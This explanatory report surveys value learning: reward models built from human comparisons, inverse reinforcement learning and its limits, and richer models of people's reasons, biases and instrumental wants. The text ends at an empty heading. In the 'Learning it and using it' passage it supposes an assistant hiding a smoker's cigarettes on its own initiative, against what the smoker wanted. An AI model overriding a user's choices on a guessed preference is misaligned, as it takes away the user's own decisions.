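# Learning human values from preferences that carry reasons, connections and motives

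## What does a ranking of preferences leave out?

Value learning is the branch of AI research that studies how a machine could infer what people want or care about, so that nobody has to write it all down in advance. The usual evidence is people's choices, such as which route someone takes to work or which of two chatbot answers they mark as better. An algorithm looks for numbers that would explain these choices. The result is a ranking of options, sometimes with a measure of how far apart they are.

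A ranking of preferences leaves out why people prefer what they do, which things they want only as a means to something else, and which wants they sometimes wish they didn't have. Researchers in AI, economics, psychology and philosophy have asked whether a machine could learn any of this, whether doing so would help it serve people better, and whether it should be allowed to act on what it learned.

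### Preferences, utilities and choices

A preference is a comparison that puts one option ahead of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that a preference always belongs to someone, so "Jo prefers tea to coffee" is different from the impersonal claim that tea is better.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so as to reproduce a person's ranking of them. In symbols, with $\succ$ for "is preferred to":

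$$A \succ B \ \text{ if and only if } \ u(A) > u(B)$$

If Jo ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking as well as 100, 7 and 0 do, because only the order matters. Theorists since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s have used gambles to give the gaps between the numbers a meaning. If Jo is indifferent between a guaranteed coffee and a coin toss between tea and water, coffee's number is halfway between the other two. Older economists used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure, which was supposed to explain why people choose as they do. Modern theorists build the utility function from preferences, so it cannot also explain them.

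A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses. Under the simplest rule, someone who takes X when Y was also available counts as considering X at least as good as Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, with no mention of mental states. Most economists never went that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but inferring preferences from choices is attractive because the observer doesn't have to trust what people say about their own minds.

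### From choices to rewards

AI researchers adopted this framework. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each situation or action, and the machine finds behaviour with a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour the reward function that would best explain it.

Nobody chooses perfectly, so the inference has to allow for slips. The most common way of doing so in AI, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is a rule called Boltzmann rationality:

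$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the person makes choice $c$, and $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the utility the person can expect from it. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. The person picks at random when $\beta = 0$ and comes closer to always taking the best option as $\beta$ grows.

Suppose taking the bus has utility 2 for someone and walking has utility 1. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of taking the bus is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%. With $\beta = 3$, it is about 95%. A value learner infers the utilities from the choices. If the person takes the bus on 73 days out of 100, the learner infers a gap of 1 between the two utilities if it assumes $\beta = 1$, or a gap of one half if it assumes $\beta = 2$. Utilities of 12 and 11 would fit the choices as well as 2 and 1.

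Chatbot developers apply nearly the same formula to text. They show annotators two answers to one prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model, meaning a model that scores outputs so as to reproduce people's comparisons. The formula behind it is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two answers to the same prompt, $r$ is the score, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers $a$. The formula is the Boltzmann rule for two options with $\beta$ set to 1, so an answer that scores 2 should beat an answer that scores 1 in 73% of comparisons. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

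Much information is lost in producing that score. Annotators may record their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that developers mostly reduce it to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. One number then has to represent honesty, tone, length, taste and any influence the screen layout had on the annotator's choice. Annotators for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, had to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that their feedback was still reduced to a single reward signal.

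*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examines conversations in which chatbot users picked a preferred response and explained why in their own words. A language model sorted their reasons into seven kinds, including factuality, fluency, creativity and agreement with the user's values. Users often gave several kinds of reason for one pick. Even in conversations about values or controversies, they mostly cited the general quality of the response, so a developer who read their picks as votes for a moral outlook would misread many of them. These findings depend on users' own accounts of their choices and on a language model's classification of those accounts.

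### Three people who buy the same cigarettes

Suppose three people pass the same kiosk on ten mornings. Each buys the same packet of cigarettes on nine mornings and walks past on the other. The contented smoker knows the risks and thinks smoking is worth them. The misinformed smoker believes smoking is harmless and would quit after learning that it isn't. The reluctant smoker knows the risks and wants to quit, but buys the packet anyway.

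A value learner that uses the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$ infers from the nine-to-one odds in each case that the utility of buying exceeds that of not buying by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Because the three records are identical, it assigns all three smokers the same utility function. A thousand mornings of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not distinguish the smokers.

The number is fine as a forecast of the eleventh morning, but it fails when something changes. If someone hands out a leaflet on lung cancer, the misinformed smoker stops buying while the other two carry on. If a free clinic opens for people who want to quit, the reluctant smoker may well sign up. These are choices as well, so a learner with more varied data would, up to a point, tell the three apart. But somebody must first suspect that beliefs or regrets matter in order to run the right test, and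 there are proofs that behaviour alone does not determine the underlying rewards.

The learner lacks different things for different smokers. For the contented smoker, it lacks reasons, the considerations a person takes to count in favour of an option. Perhaps the smoker likes the taste, or ten minutes outside with colleagues. If the kiosk closed, a helpful assistant would suggest another brand in the first case and a coffee break in the second, but the figure of 2.2 supports neither suggestion. Similarly, someone choosing between designs for a building may rank them one way for cost and another way for beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers often treat these partial rankings as the person's different reasons. The person weighs them to reach an overall ranking, and the weighing cannot be worked out from that ranking.

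The misinformed smoker also wants to stay healthy, and wants it more than cigarettes, but sees no link between the two. A ranking could list "cigarettes over no cigarettes" and "health over illness" without showing that one affects the other. Many wants depend on further wants. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they plan to heat a room or build a shelter. The wood has instrumental value, which means it matters because it raises the chance of something else the person values. If the plan changes, or the belief about what wood is good for, the preference should change too.

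The reluctant smoker has enough facts and reasons, but the record leaves out endorsement, which is a person's approval, on reflection, of having or acting on a desire. This smoker has a preference about a preference (a meta-preference), and a record of nine purchases in ten doesn't show it.

Actual smokers seldom fit only one of the three cases. A person can be both misinformed and reluctant, and the misinformed smoker's belief that "it does no harm" is also a reason, though a false one.

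### Reason, rationale and motive

A ranking also leaves out motive, which is what actually moves a person to choose, whether or not the person would cite it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a corrupt finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity in children, which is a good reason for it, but her motive is to help her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks.

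Suppose her decision went into a training set with a note attached: "This will reduce child obesity." Such a note is a rationale, a stated reason given to a learning system along with a choice. The note is true, and she may even believe it. But a system that treated it as her real reason would predict that she would support a better anti-obesity measure even if it hurt her husband's firm, and that prediction would probably be wrong.

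People can have a reason without acting on it even when no corruption is involved. In another of the entry's examples, someone has two reasons to vacuum the house early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person may recognise both and act on only one, so even a complete and honest list of their reasons may not show which one motivated them.

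Philosophers often reserve "reason" for facts that actually favour an action, which would exclude the misinformed smoker's false belief. The entry does not count jealousy as a "motivating reason" because it is a state of mind, not a consideration. The wider senses of these terms are more useful for a value learner, because false beliefs and jealousy both affect what people choose.

### The complaint inside AI research

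Economists raised this problem long before AI researchers did. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and Albert Hirschman wrote in 1984 about people's preferences over their own preferences. In AI, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) was an early and direct statement of the problem. The standard definition of a preference is a function that takes the state of a person and of the world and outputs a decision. Sotala granted that this suits economists, who can then model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it, but objected that it treats preferences as "atomic units with no internal structure".

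Sotala listed several things that such units cannot capture. One is inner conflict, as in the addict who desires a drug and desires not to desire it. Another is the difference between wanting and liking, which have distinct processes in the brain, so that a person can crave something without enjoying it. A third example comes from a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get the tray with two, although they understand the rule. A literal reading of their choices would be that they prefer fewer treats. (Sotala presumed that the children were unhappy with the result. The experimenters did not report it.)

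A change in American property law best shows what a ranking leaves out. The law once held that landowners owned all the air above their land. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because it took away little that landowners cared about and made air travel possible. A system that had recorded only "landowners prefer owning everything above their land" could not have judged the change acceptable. A utility function defined over complete futures can include a world with aeroplanes, but a learner could not have worked out that world's value from choices made before aeroplanes existed.

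Sotala proposed treating values as concepts that have taken on positive or negative feeling through past rewards, and having a machine map those concepts before it ranked anything. This theory has held up less well than Sotala's criticism of preference rankings. Sotala acknowledged that it was too unspecific to yield new predictions and did not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

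Eight years later, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made a broader criticism. They call a cluster of views "preferentist": that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents ought to maximise expected utility, and that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. Their central claim about human psychology is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often with the help of thick evaluative concepts, such as honesty or health, which both describe and evaluate. "Preference" is thin by comparison, since it conveys only that one option is better, not how. They argue that a system is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways that person would endorse if it lacks the reasons behind them. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit a social role, such as that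 of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on.

The paper accepts reward functions for some tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they can usually say how much they would pay for better quality, so a single score works well enough. The paper disputes the use of reward functions in systems that work across many areas of a person's life. It is broad by design and describes itself as a critical review, not a decisive proof of any one thesis.

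According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some psychologists hold that people construct their overall preferences on the spot, influenced by how the question is framed, and that the reasons they give are often rationalisations made up afterwards. If so, many of the reasons a machine gathered would not be what produced the preferences. Much of the case for learning from reasons depends on how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

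*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) repeats the complaint that preference models capture "the what of a choice, not the why". A review by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, gives a sense of how far the field has taken this complaint into account. They began with four highly cited papers on training AI systems from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of its authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines values and whether it treats them as preferences or as principles.

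They found that all but about twenty of the papers (79%) neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and that 82% use preferences in place of values.

The second figure is more reliable, because pairs of readers agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values at all. Cohen's kappa for the question about defining values was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 means readers agreed no more than chance would produce and 1 means they always agreed. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the rates they list for each question average about 70%. The four papers they started from all use human comparisons or closely related feedback, so the papers that cite them were always likely to rely on preferences. The review is good evidence about that large and influential line of work, but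 weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole.

### Learning it and using it

Can a machine learn people's reasons, the connections between their wants, and what they endorse? If it can, may it use what it has learned? Both questions recur throughout the rest of this report.

A good answer to the first question does not settle the second. A shopping assistant that knew what all three smokers believed and wanted might tell the misinformed smoker about lung cancer, and few people would object. It is much harder to say whether the assistant should hide the cigarettes from the reluctant smoker, who has not asked it to, and the answer depends partly on what makes a person's life go well. An assistant that only thinks it knows what the smokers want poses the greatest risk to the contented smoker. From the purchases alone, it cannot rule out that this smoker secretly wants to quit, and if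 it acts on that guess, it will override someone whose purchases reflected exactly what they wanted.

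## Can choices alone show why someone wants something?

A learner that sees only purchases cannot tell a contented smoker from a reluctant one. To do so, it would need an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions, even if it knew what a person would do in every situation. Researchers have proposed several such assumptions, and some hold up much better than others.

### When the person makes no mistakes

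Suppose first that the person always chooses sensibly, apart from random slips, and that the learner knows exactly how likely each action is in each situation. The learner still has too little information to work out the person's rewards, patience and beliefs about what each action leads to. In a toy problem with two situations and two actions in each, the learner has two numbers about behaviour but eleven unknowns, by the count in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026).

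One consequence is that the learner cannot separate means from ends. Take any reward function $r(s,a)$ for doing action $a$ in situation $s$, attach an arbitrary number $h$ to each situation, and define

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the weight the person gives to later rewards. The new function adds a bonus when the person enters certain situations and subtracts it when they leave, so it predicts the same behaviour as the old one.

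Suppose someone walks to a bakery every morning. One reward function gives 10 points for bread. Another gives 5 points for setting off and 10 for bread, and takes away 5 for coming home from the bakery. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, a trip for bread is worth 10 points under either function, so the person's daily walks fit both. But if a flood closes the road and anyone who sets off has to turn back before reaching the bakery, the person stays home under the first function and still sets off every morning under the second, because setting off earns 5 points.

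The learner inferred a gap of 2.2 between buying and not buying for all three smokers, and this number has the same weakness. Rawat and Rust note that a learner can always fit behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, which gives the same gap of 2.2 for the smokers. But the number combines the reward of the action itself with the value of everything the person expects to follow from it. It includes the taste, the break with colleagues and any expected harm to health, in unknown proportions.

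Economists usually handle this problem by making assumptions about some of the unknowns. They may assume they know the reward for one option, such as doing nothing, or that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The second assumption, called rational expectations, is false for the misinformed smoker. Economists can also assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want only to win the game, and could then estimate what they believed about where to aim.

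Observing someone in different situations also helps. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a person's concern for others. An observer who watches only one group can't tell what its members want for themselves, even if the observer knows how altruistic each of them is. Watching the same people in several groups can resolve this. These results all require the learner to know how a person turns rewards into actions.

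### When the mistakes are unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that requirement. They split a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ describes what the person wants. The planner $p$ is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. Together they produce the policy $\pi$, a full list of what the person would do in every possible situation:

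$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows $\pi$ perfectly, so further observation cannot teach it anything. It then has to work out $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$, their combined result. This is like recovering two numbers from their product, when 12 could be 3 × 4, 1 × 12 or −3 × −4.

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

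In a simplified record, the reluctant smoker buys a packet whenever they pass the kiosk. At least five explanations fit this behaviour.

| Explanation | Reward for buying | Reward for walking past | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to quit but gives in | 0 | 1 | Picks the higher reward, unless cigarettes are in sight, and then buys |
| Wants exactly what they do | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
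| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Buys, whatever the rewards |
| Wants the opposite of what they do | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |
| Wants to smoke, tries to quit, gives in | 0 | −1 | Picks the lower reward, unless cigarettes are in sight, and then buys |

The last explanation takes the first and reverses both what the smoker wants and how the smoker plans. The smoker now wants cigarettes but plans backwards, and so aims to quit. The same weakness for cigarettes then spoils the backward plan.

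All five rows of the table predict a purchase every time, but they call for different help. An assistant that accepted the first would mention the free clinic, while one that accepted the second would look for a cheaper packet. Even if the smoker signed up for the clinic, the learner could keep every row by extending it. For example, a smoker who wants exactly what they do would now also want to sign up, and one who wants the opposite of what they do would hate signing up.

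This ambiguity is worse than the one about the bakery, because watching the person in more environments may not remove it. It can also lead to very bad mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the assistant's conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

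### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't rule out the theory that the smoker wants the opposite of everything they do, though most people would expect it to.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a pair's planner on its reward function takes little extra code and produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few lines of code can also turn the policy into an explanation in which the person wants nothing, wants to do exactly what they do, or wants the opposite. These three explanations are about as simple as any can be. Flipping the signs of the sensible pair also takes very little code, so the explanation in which the smoker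 wants to quit and the one in which the smoker plans backwards are about equally simple.

This much is proven, assuming a programming language in which those conversions are short. Someone could design a language that names the sensible explanation with a single character, but that would build the answer into the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need thousands of such details. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. None of this proves the conjecture, but the conclusion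 doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible explanation were only as simple as its mirror image, we could not use simplicity to choose between them.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. The problem remains if we count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three simplest pairs, but it would allow mixtures of them.

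### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an absurd explanation can fit all of someone's behaviour, but it gives no reason to believe such an explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree, so people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. The researchers call these "normative assumptions" because they include views about what counts as acting reasonably. They hope a small set of these assumptions would be enough to infer what someone wants from their behaviour.

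In limited areas, a crude assumption about how people choose can be enough to learn what they want. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that used 110 million trips to learn what drivers want, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The system relied on the assumption that drivers choose fairly good routes for their own purposes. An engineer who assumed that drivers always pick the worst route could have fitted a model to the same trips, but it would have recommended terrible routes.

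Choosing whichever assumption best predicts behaviour is risky, because that assumption can be wrong about why the person acts. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in an essay on what goes wrong when a learner has a mistaken model of the person. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of a goal they will reach on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will be right on 99 days out of 100, and may score higher than one that accounts for the goal but has a few details wrong. Steinhardt and Evans grant that closer observation, such as of how the person goes about the work, might favour the true explanation.

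The process behind a choice is another source of evidence. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that he holds those two cards. These opposite motives lead to the same call. Someone who could read the procedure in her head would see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. They would still need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave that problem open.

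### Inferring beliefs, temptations and wants together

The most direct reply is to model the mistakes people are likely to make and infer them along with their preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). One of their motivating examples is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit.

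They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay. If the delay is measured in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44, which beats $100 in 30 days, worth about $3.23. A person who discounts this way plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 on day 30. A "naive" agent does not foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

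In the test world, someone walks around a small grid looking for lunch. The naive walker heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. The sophisticated walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The algorithm calculates how likely the observed walk is under each possible combination of preferences, beliefs, type of agent, strength of discounting and random error, then updates the probability of each combination by Bayes' rule. From the naive walk, it infers that the walker either acts very randomly or gave in to temptation. If it was temptation, the walker must value the café more than the donuts, but not by much, or they would not have gone into the donut shop.

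The same reasoning could help with the reluctant smoker. If this smoker sometimes takes a route that is five minutes longer but doesn't pass the kiosk, the detour is evidence of a wish not to buy cigarettes. It isn't conclusive, since the smoker may just like walking.

Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human judges in three experiments:

- They showed 120 people one of the two walks, after earlier walks that suggested a taste for the café, and asked them to rate possible explanations. Giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, got the highest ratings.
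- They asked 31 people to explain the naive walk and 40 to explain the sophisticated one in their own words, without saying what the walker knew or liked. People and algorithm agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation. False beliefs and simple preferences came out ahead of temptation.
- They showed 50 people a walker who chose the donut shop twice and the café once, and asked which the walker preferred. The algorithm gave the café a probability of 0.59, and 54% of the people chose it.

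The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. An even split would still count against the rule that people most want what they choose most often. But the walkers were fictional and had no real preferences, so the experiments measured how well the algorithm agreed with human judges. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the algorithm reproduced some of the normative assumptions that people share. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a better standard.

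Leaving a bias out of the model can lead to serious errors about what someone values. Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who has nine days to write a paper and doesn't start until the last day. After six days, an algorithm that allowed only for random slips was very confident that this person did not care about the paper, but one that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident of that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that psychologists have not yet discovered every important bias, so any list of them will be incomplete.

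*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a less demanding method for chatbot training. It lowers the reliability parameter $\beta$ for comparisons where a bias seems likely, so that those comparisons count for less. Nobody has to describe each bias, but someone still has to judge where biases are likely. And if annotators always lean the same way, say towards longer answers, a lower $\beta$ weakens the effect of that bias without reversing it.

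### People who are still finding out what they like

Some mistakes disappear with experience. Someone new to a streaming service may try several kinds of film before settling on thrillers, and their early choices reveal little about their tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can learn by watching someone who is still learning what they like. The answer depends on how the person learns.

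Suppose the observer knows only that the person's choices eventually become, on average, about as good as the best option. The observer can then easily find the best option by guessing that it is whatever the person chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values the other options. The proof uses the example of someone who always chooses the same thing. They would behave identically whether they loved that thing and cared for nothing else or liked everything equally. Similarly, the contented smoker's daily purchase of the same brand doesn't show which brand he would buy if the kiosk ran out of it.

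The observer can learn more if the person follows the Boltzmann rule, because such a person still sometimes chooses worse options. The observer can then recover the whole pattern of values from how often the person chooses each option, and its average error shrinks over time. This requires the observer to know $\beta$ and the person's own estimates to approach the truth. The misinformed smoker fits the second condition poorly, because the harm from smoking may take decades to show.

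People may also misread the results of their choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks among options that either succeed or fail. If the user mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that works 40% of the time seems to work 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot distinguish this user from one who reads results correctly and whose option does work 70% of the time, no matter how long the observer watches.

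The observer can do better by making an option fail many times in a row and seeing how the user responds. A clear-sighted user gives up on the option, while a user with confirmation bias, who dismisses failures more readily the more they already believe in the option, keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of forced failures is enough to distinguish these two users, if the user starts out confident enough. The test can't detect some other biases. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but notices every failure reacts to the forced failures exactly as a clear-sighted user would.

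The proof works because it allows only two kinds of user. A third kind, someone who does the opposite of what they want, could also have kept choosing the failing option. Intervention gives the learner better data, but the learner still needs an assumption about how people can go wrong to interpret it.

### Telling kindness from guilt

Motives raise the same difficulty even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose someone can choose between getting 5 points while a stranger gets 1, and both of them getting 3. Choosing 3 each might show that they care about the stranger, or only that they feel uncomfortable being ahead.

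Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, separate these motives by giving each its own weight in a utility function. In a simplified form, with $x$ for the chooser's points and $y$ for the stranger's:

$$U = a\,x + b\,y - e\,\max(y-x,\,0) - g\,\max(x-y,\,0)$$

The weights stand for self-interest ($a$), altruism ($b$), envy ($e$) and guilt ($g$). When the total is fixed, as in the example, giving points away also narrows the gap, so a high $b$ and a high $g$ can produce the same choice. But if the options are 3 points each, or 3 for the chooser and 5 for the stranger, an altruist takes the second, while someone who only dislikes being ahead has no reason to. Stanley and colleagues therefore varied all the payoffs at random to tell these motives apart.

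In simulations where the true weights were known, the model's estimates of altruism correlated with the true values at 0.89 after 24 rounds. The simulated choosers followed the same kind of formula that the model assumed, so the result shows that the method works when its assumptions are true.

They also tested whether people infer motives this way. In one experiment, 83 participants predicted the choices of four computer characters: one selfish, one competitive, one that wanted the most for both players and one that harmed itself. The model matched participants' predictions much better than versions that could not remember or could not learn. It also beat more than 15,000 models that sorted the characters into a few fixed types. In a second experiment, 73 students played against each other. Most put positive weight on a stranger's points, but about nine times as much on their own.

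The model assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann rule and care only about who ends up with what. It leaves out reputation, social norms and the wish to think well of oneself. The students knew they might meet the same partner again with the roles reversed, which gave them a selfish reason to be generous. The model would count that generosity as altruism. It can distinguish only the motives in its formula, and it treats any other motive as the one it most resembles.

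### Mistakes as a way of saving effort

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assumption more general than a list of biases, "resource rationality", under which many apparent mistakes come from using limited time and attention sensibly. Habits save people from planning each day afresh. People overestimate the risk of dramatic events because they judge from a few examples, and it makes sense for those examples to include extreme ones. A learner that accounts for this kind of mistake can infer a goal even from a plan that failed, and it can give more weight to choices the person thought about for longer.

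Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this assumption "may avoid" the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found, and it looks promising against some of the absurd explanations. Finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best, so a shortage of time would not lead anyone to aim for the worst. But the assumption can't rule out the explanation that a smoker wants to do exactly what they do, because on that explanation the smoker makes no mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise a version of this difficulty: without limits on what people can want, a utility function can award a point for the exact sequence of actions that the person took. So the learner needs an assumption about what people want as well as one about their mistakes.

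Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a related idea, that biases were efficient in the environments where humans evolved. They objected that it would be extremely hard to apply, and that it confuses what people want with what evolution favoured. The second objection is weaker against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who focus on the limits on a person's thinking now and need not appeal to evolution.

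Resource rationality fits the misinformed smoker fairly well, because few people have time to check everything they believe. It fits the reluctant smoker less well, because someone who has thought about quitting for years and still buys cigarettes has had time to think. Giving extra weight to considered choices would help here, because signing up for a quit-smoking clinic usually takes more thought than buying a packet at a kiosk. But a learner that does this assumes that people's considered choices are better evidence of what they want than their impulsive ones, and that assumption is disputed.

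## How can a model represent reasons and the links between wants?

Even a learner that made all the right assumptions about people's mistakes would need a way to store what it learned. If it stores one number for each option, it can't record that someone wants a vaccination only because they want to avoid flu. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have designed several structures that can represent such facts, though the data to fill them may be hard to get.

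### Inferring one want from another

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) introduces the value generalization problem. People can demonstrate their attitudes to only a small share of the things they care about, so a learner has to predict the rest. In the paper's example, most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom, but few have ever had a chance to show it. A learner could match every attitude a person has shown and still be wrong about all the others.

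The problem grows with the power of the system. A music player only has to predict which songs someone will like, but a system that could cause new kinds of catastrophe would need to predict how people would feel about events that have never happened.

Statistical methods can predict some wants. Spotify can guess whether someone will like a band they have never heard, because many other listeners have left records of their tastes. But many wants depend on the details of one person's life, so other people's records don't predict them well, and nobody has left a record of their attitude to something unprecedented.

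De Font-Reaulx proposes to infer wants from other wants. Existing methods, such as that of Evans and colleagues, already explain actions by wants and beliefs together. Wants can explain other wants in the same way, because people value many things only as a means to something else. In symbols, the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is the value the outcome has for its own sake, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the outcomes it affects. Its impact on one of them, $x$, is the difference it makes to what the person can expect:

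$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own.

In the paper's example, Miriam is considering a flu vaccination. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and staying free of it is worth 0, and she believes that vaccination would cut her risk from 0.4 to 0.1. Her expected value is −10 with the vaccine and −40 without it, so vaccination is worth 30 to her. If the pain of the injection is worth −5, the total falls to 25. If she were already immune, vaccination would not change her risk, and only the −5 would remain.

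The probabilities have to describe causal effects. If people mostly get vaccinated during outbreaks, learning that Miriam has had the injection could raise an observer's estimate of her flu risk, because it suggests there is an outbreak. The formula should use the risk she would face if she had the injection and nothing else changed.

Longer chains also need a fixed zero point. Suppose Miriam will be vaccinated if she takes a bus trip to the clinic and won't be otherwise. Ignoring pain, the formula gives being vaccinated a value of 30 and not being vaccinated a value of −30, so it gives the trip a value of 60, even though the trip achieves only the vaccination. Counting "not vaccinated" as 0 gives the correct value of 30. This problem doesn't arise in the paper's own example, which has only one link.

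With these links, a learner can reason in both directions. If it knows that Miriam dreads flu and trusts the vaccine, it can predict that she will want the injection. If it sees her have the injection, it can guess that she wants to avoid flu and would therefore also like to sit away from a coughing colleague.

### Why a utility function has no "because"

Suppose Omar also gets vaccinated. He dreads flu as much as Miriam does but doesn't believe the vaccine works. His employer pays him a bonus for getting vaccinated that he values at 30, and the injection hurts him as much as it hurts her. Vaccination is worth 25 and flu −100 to both of them, so they have the same utility function over these two outcomes.

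Omar and Miriam would want different things if their circumstances changed. If the employer dropped the bonus, Omar would lose interest in the vaccine, but Miriam would still want it. If a cheap nasal spray came out that Miriam trusted as much as the injection, she would want the spray instead.

De Font-Reaulx attributes this loss of information partly to inverse reinforcement learning. An algorithm that observes Miriam getting the injection may infer that vaccination is rewarding in itself. It would then keep arranging vaccinations after flu had died out, and would have no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid flu.

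A decision theorist could reply that nobody should assign a basic utility to vaccination. In the standard theory, people have utilities for complete outcomes, such as "sore arm, no flu, no bonus", and beliefs about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Vaccination gets its value from the outcomes it makes more likely, and the "because" that links them is in the beliefs. This reply is correct, but it supports the main point that utilities alone are not enough. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning already has suitable tools in systems that plan ahead using a model of how the world works. The objection applies to learners that attach a score directly to vaccination without recording where it came from.

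### Reasons as properties that people notice

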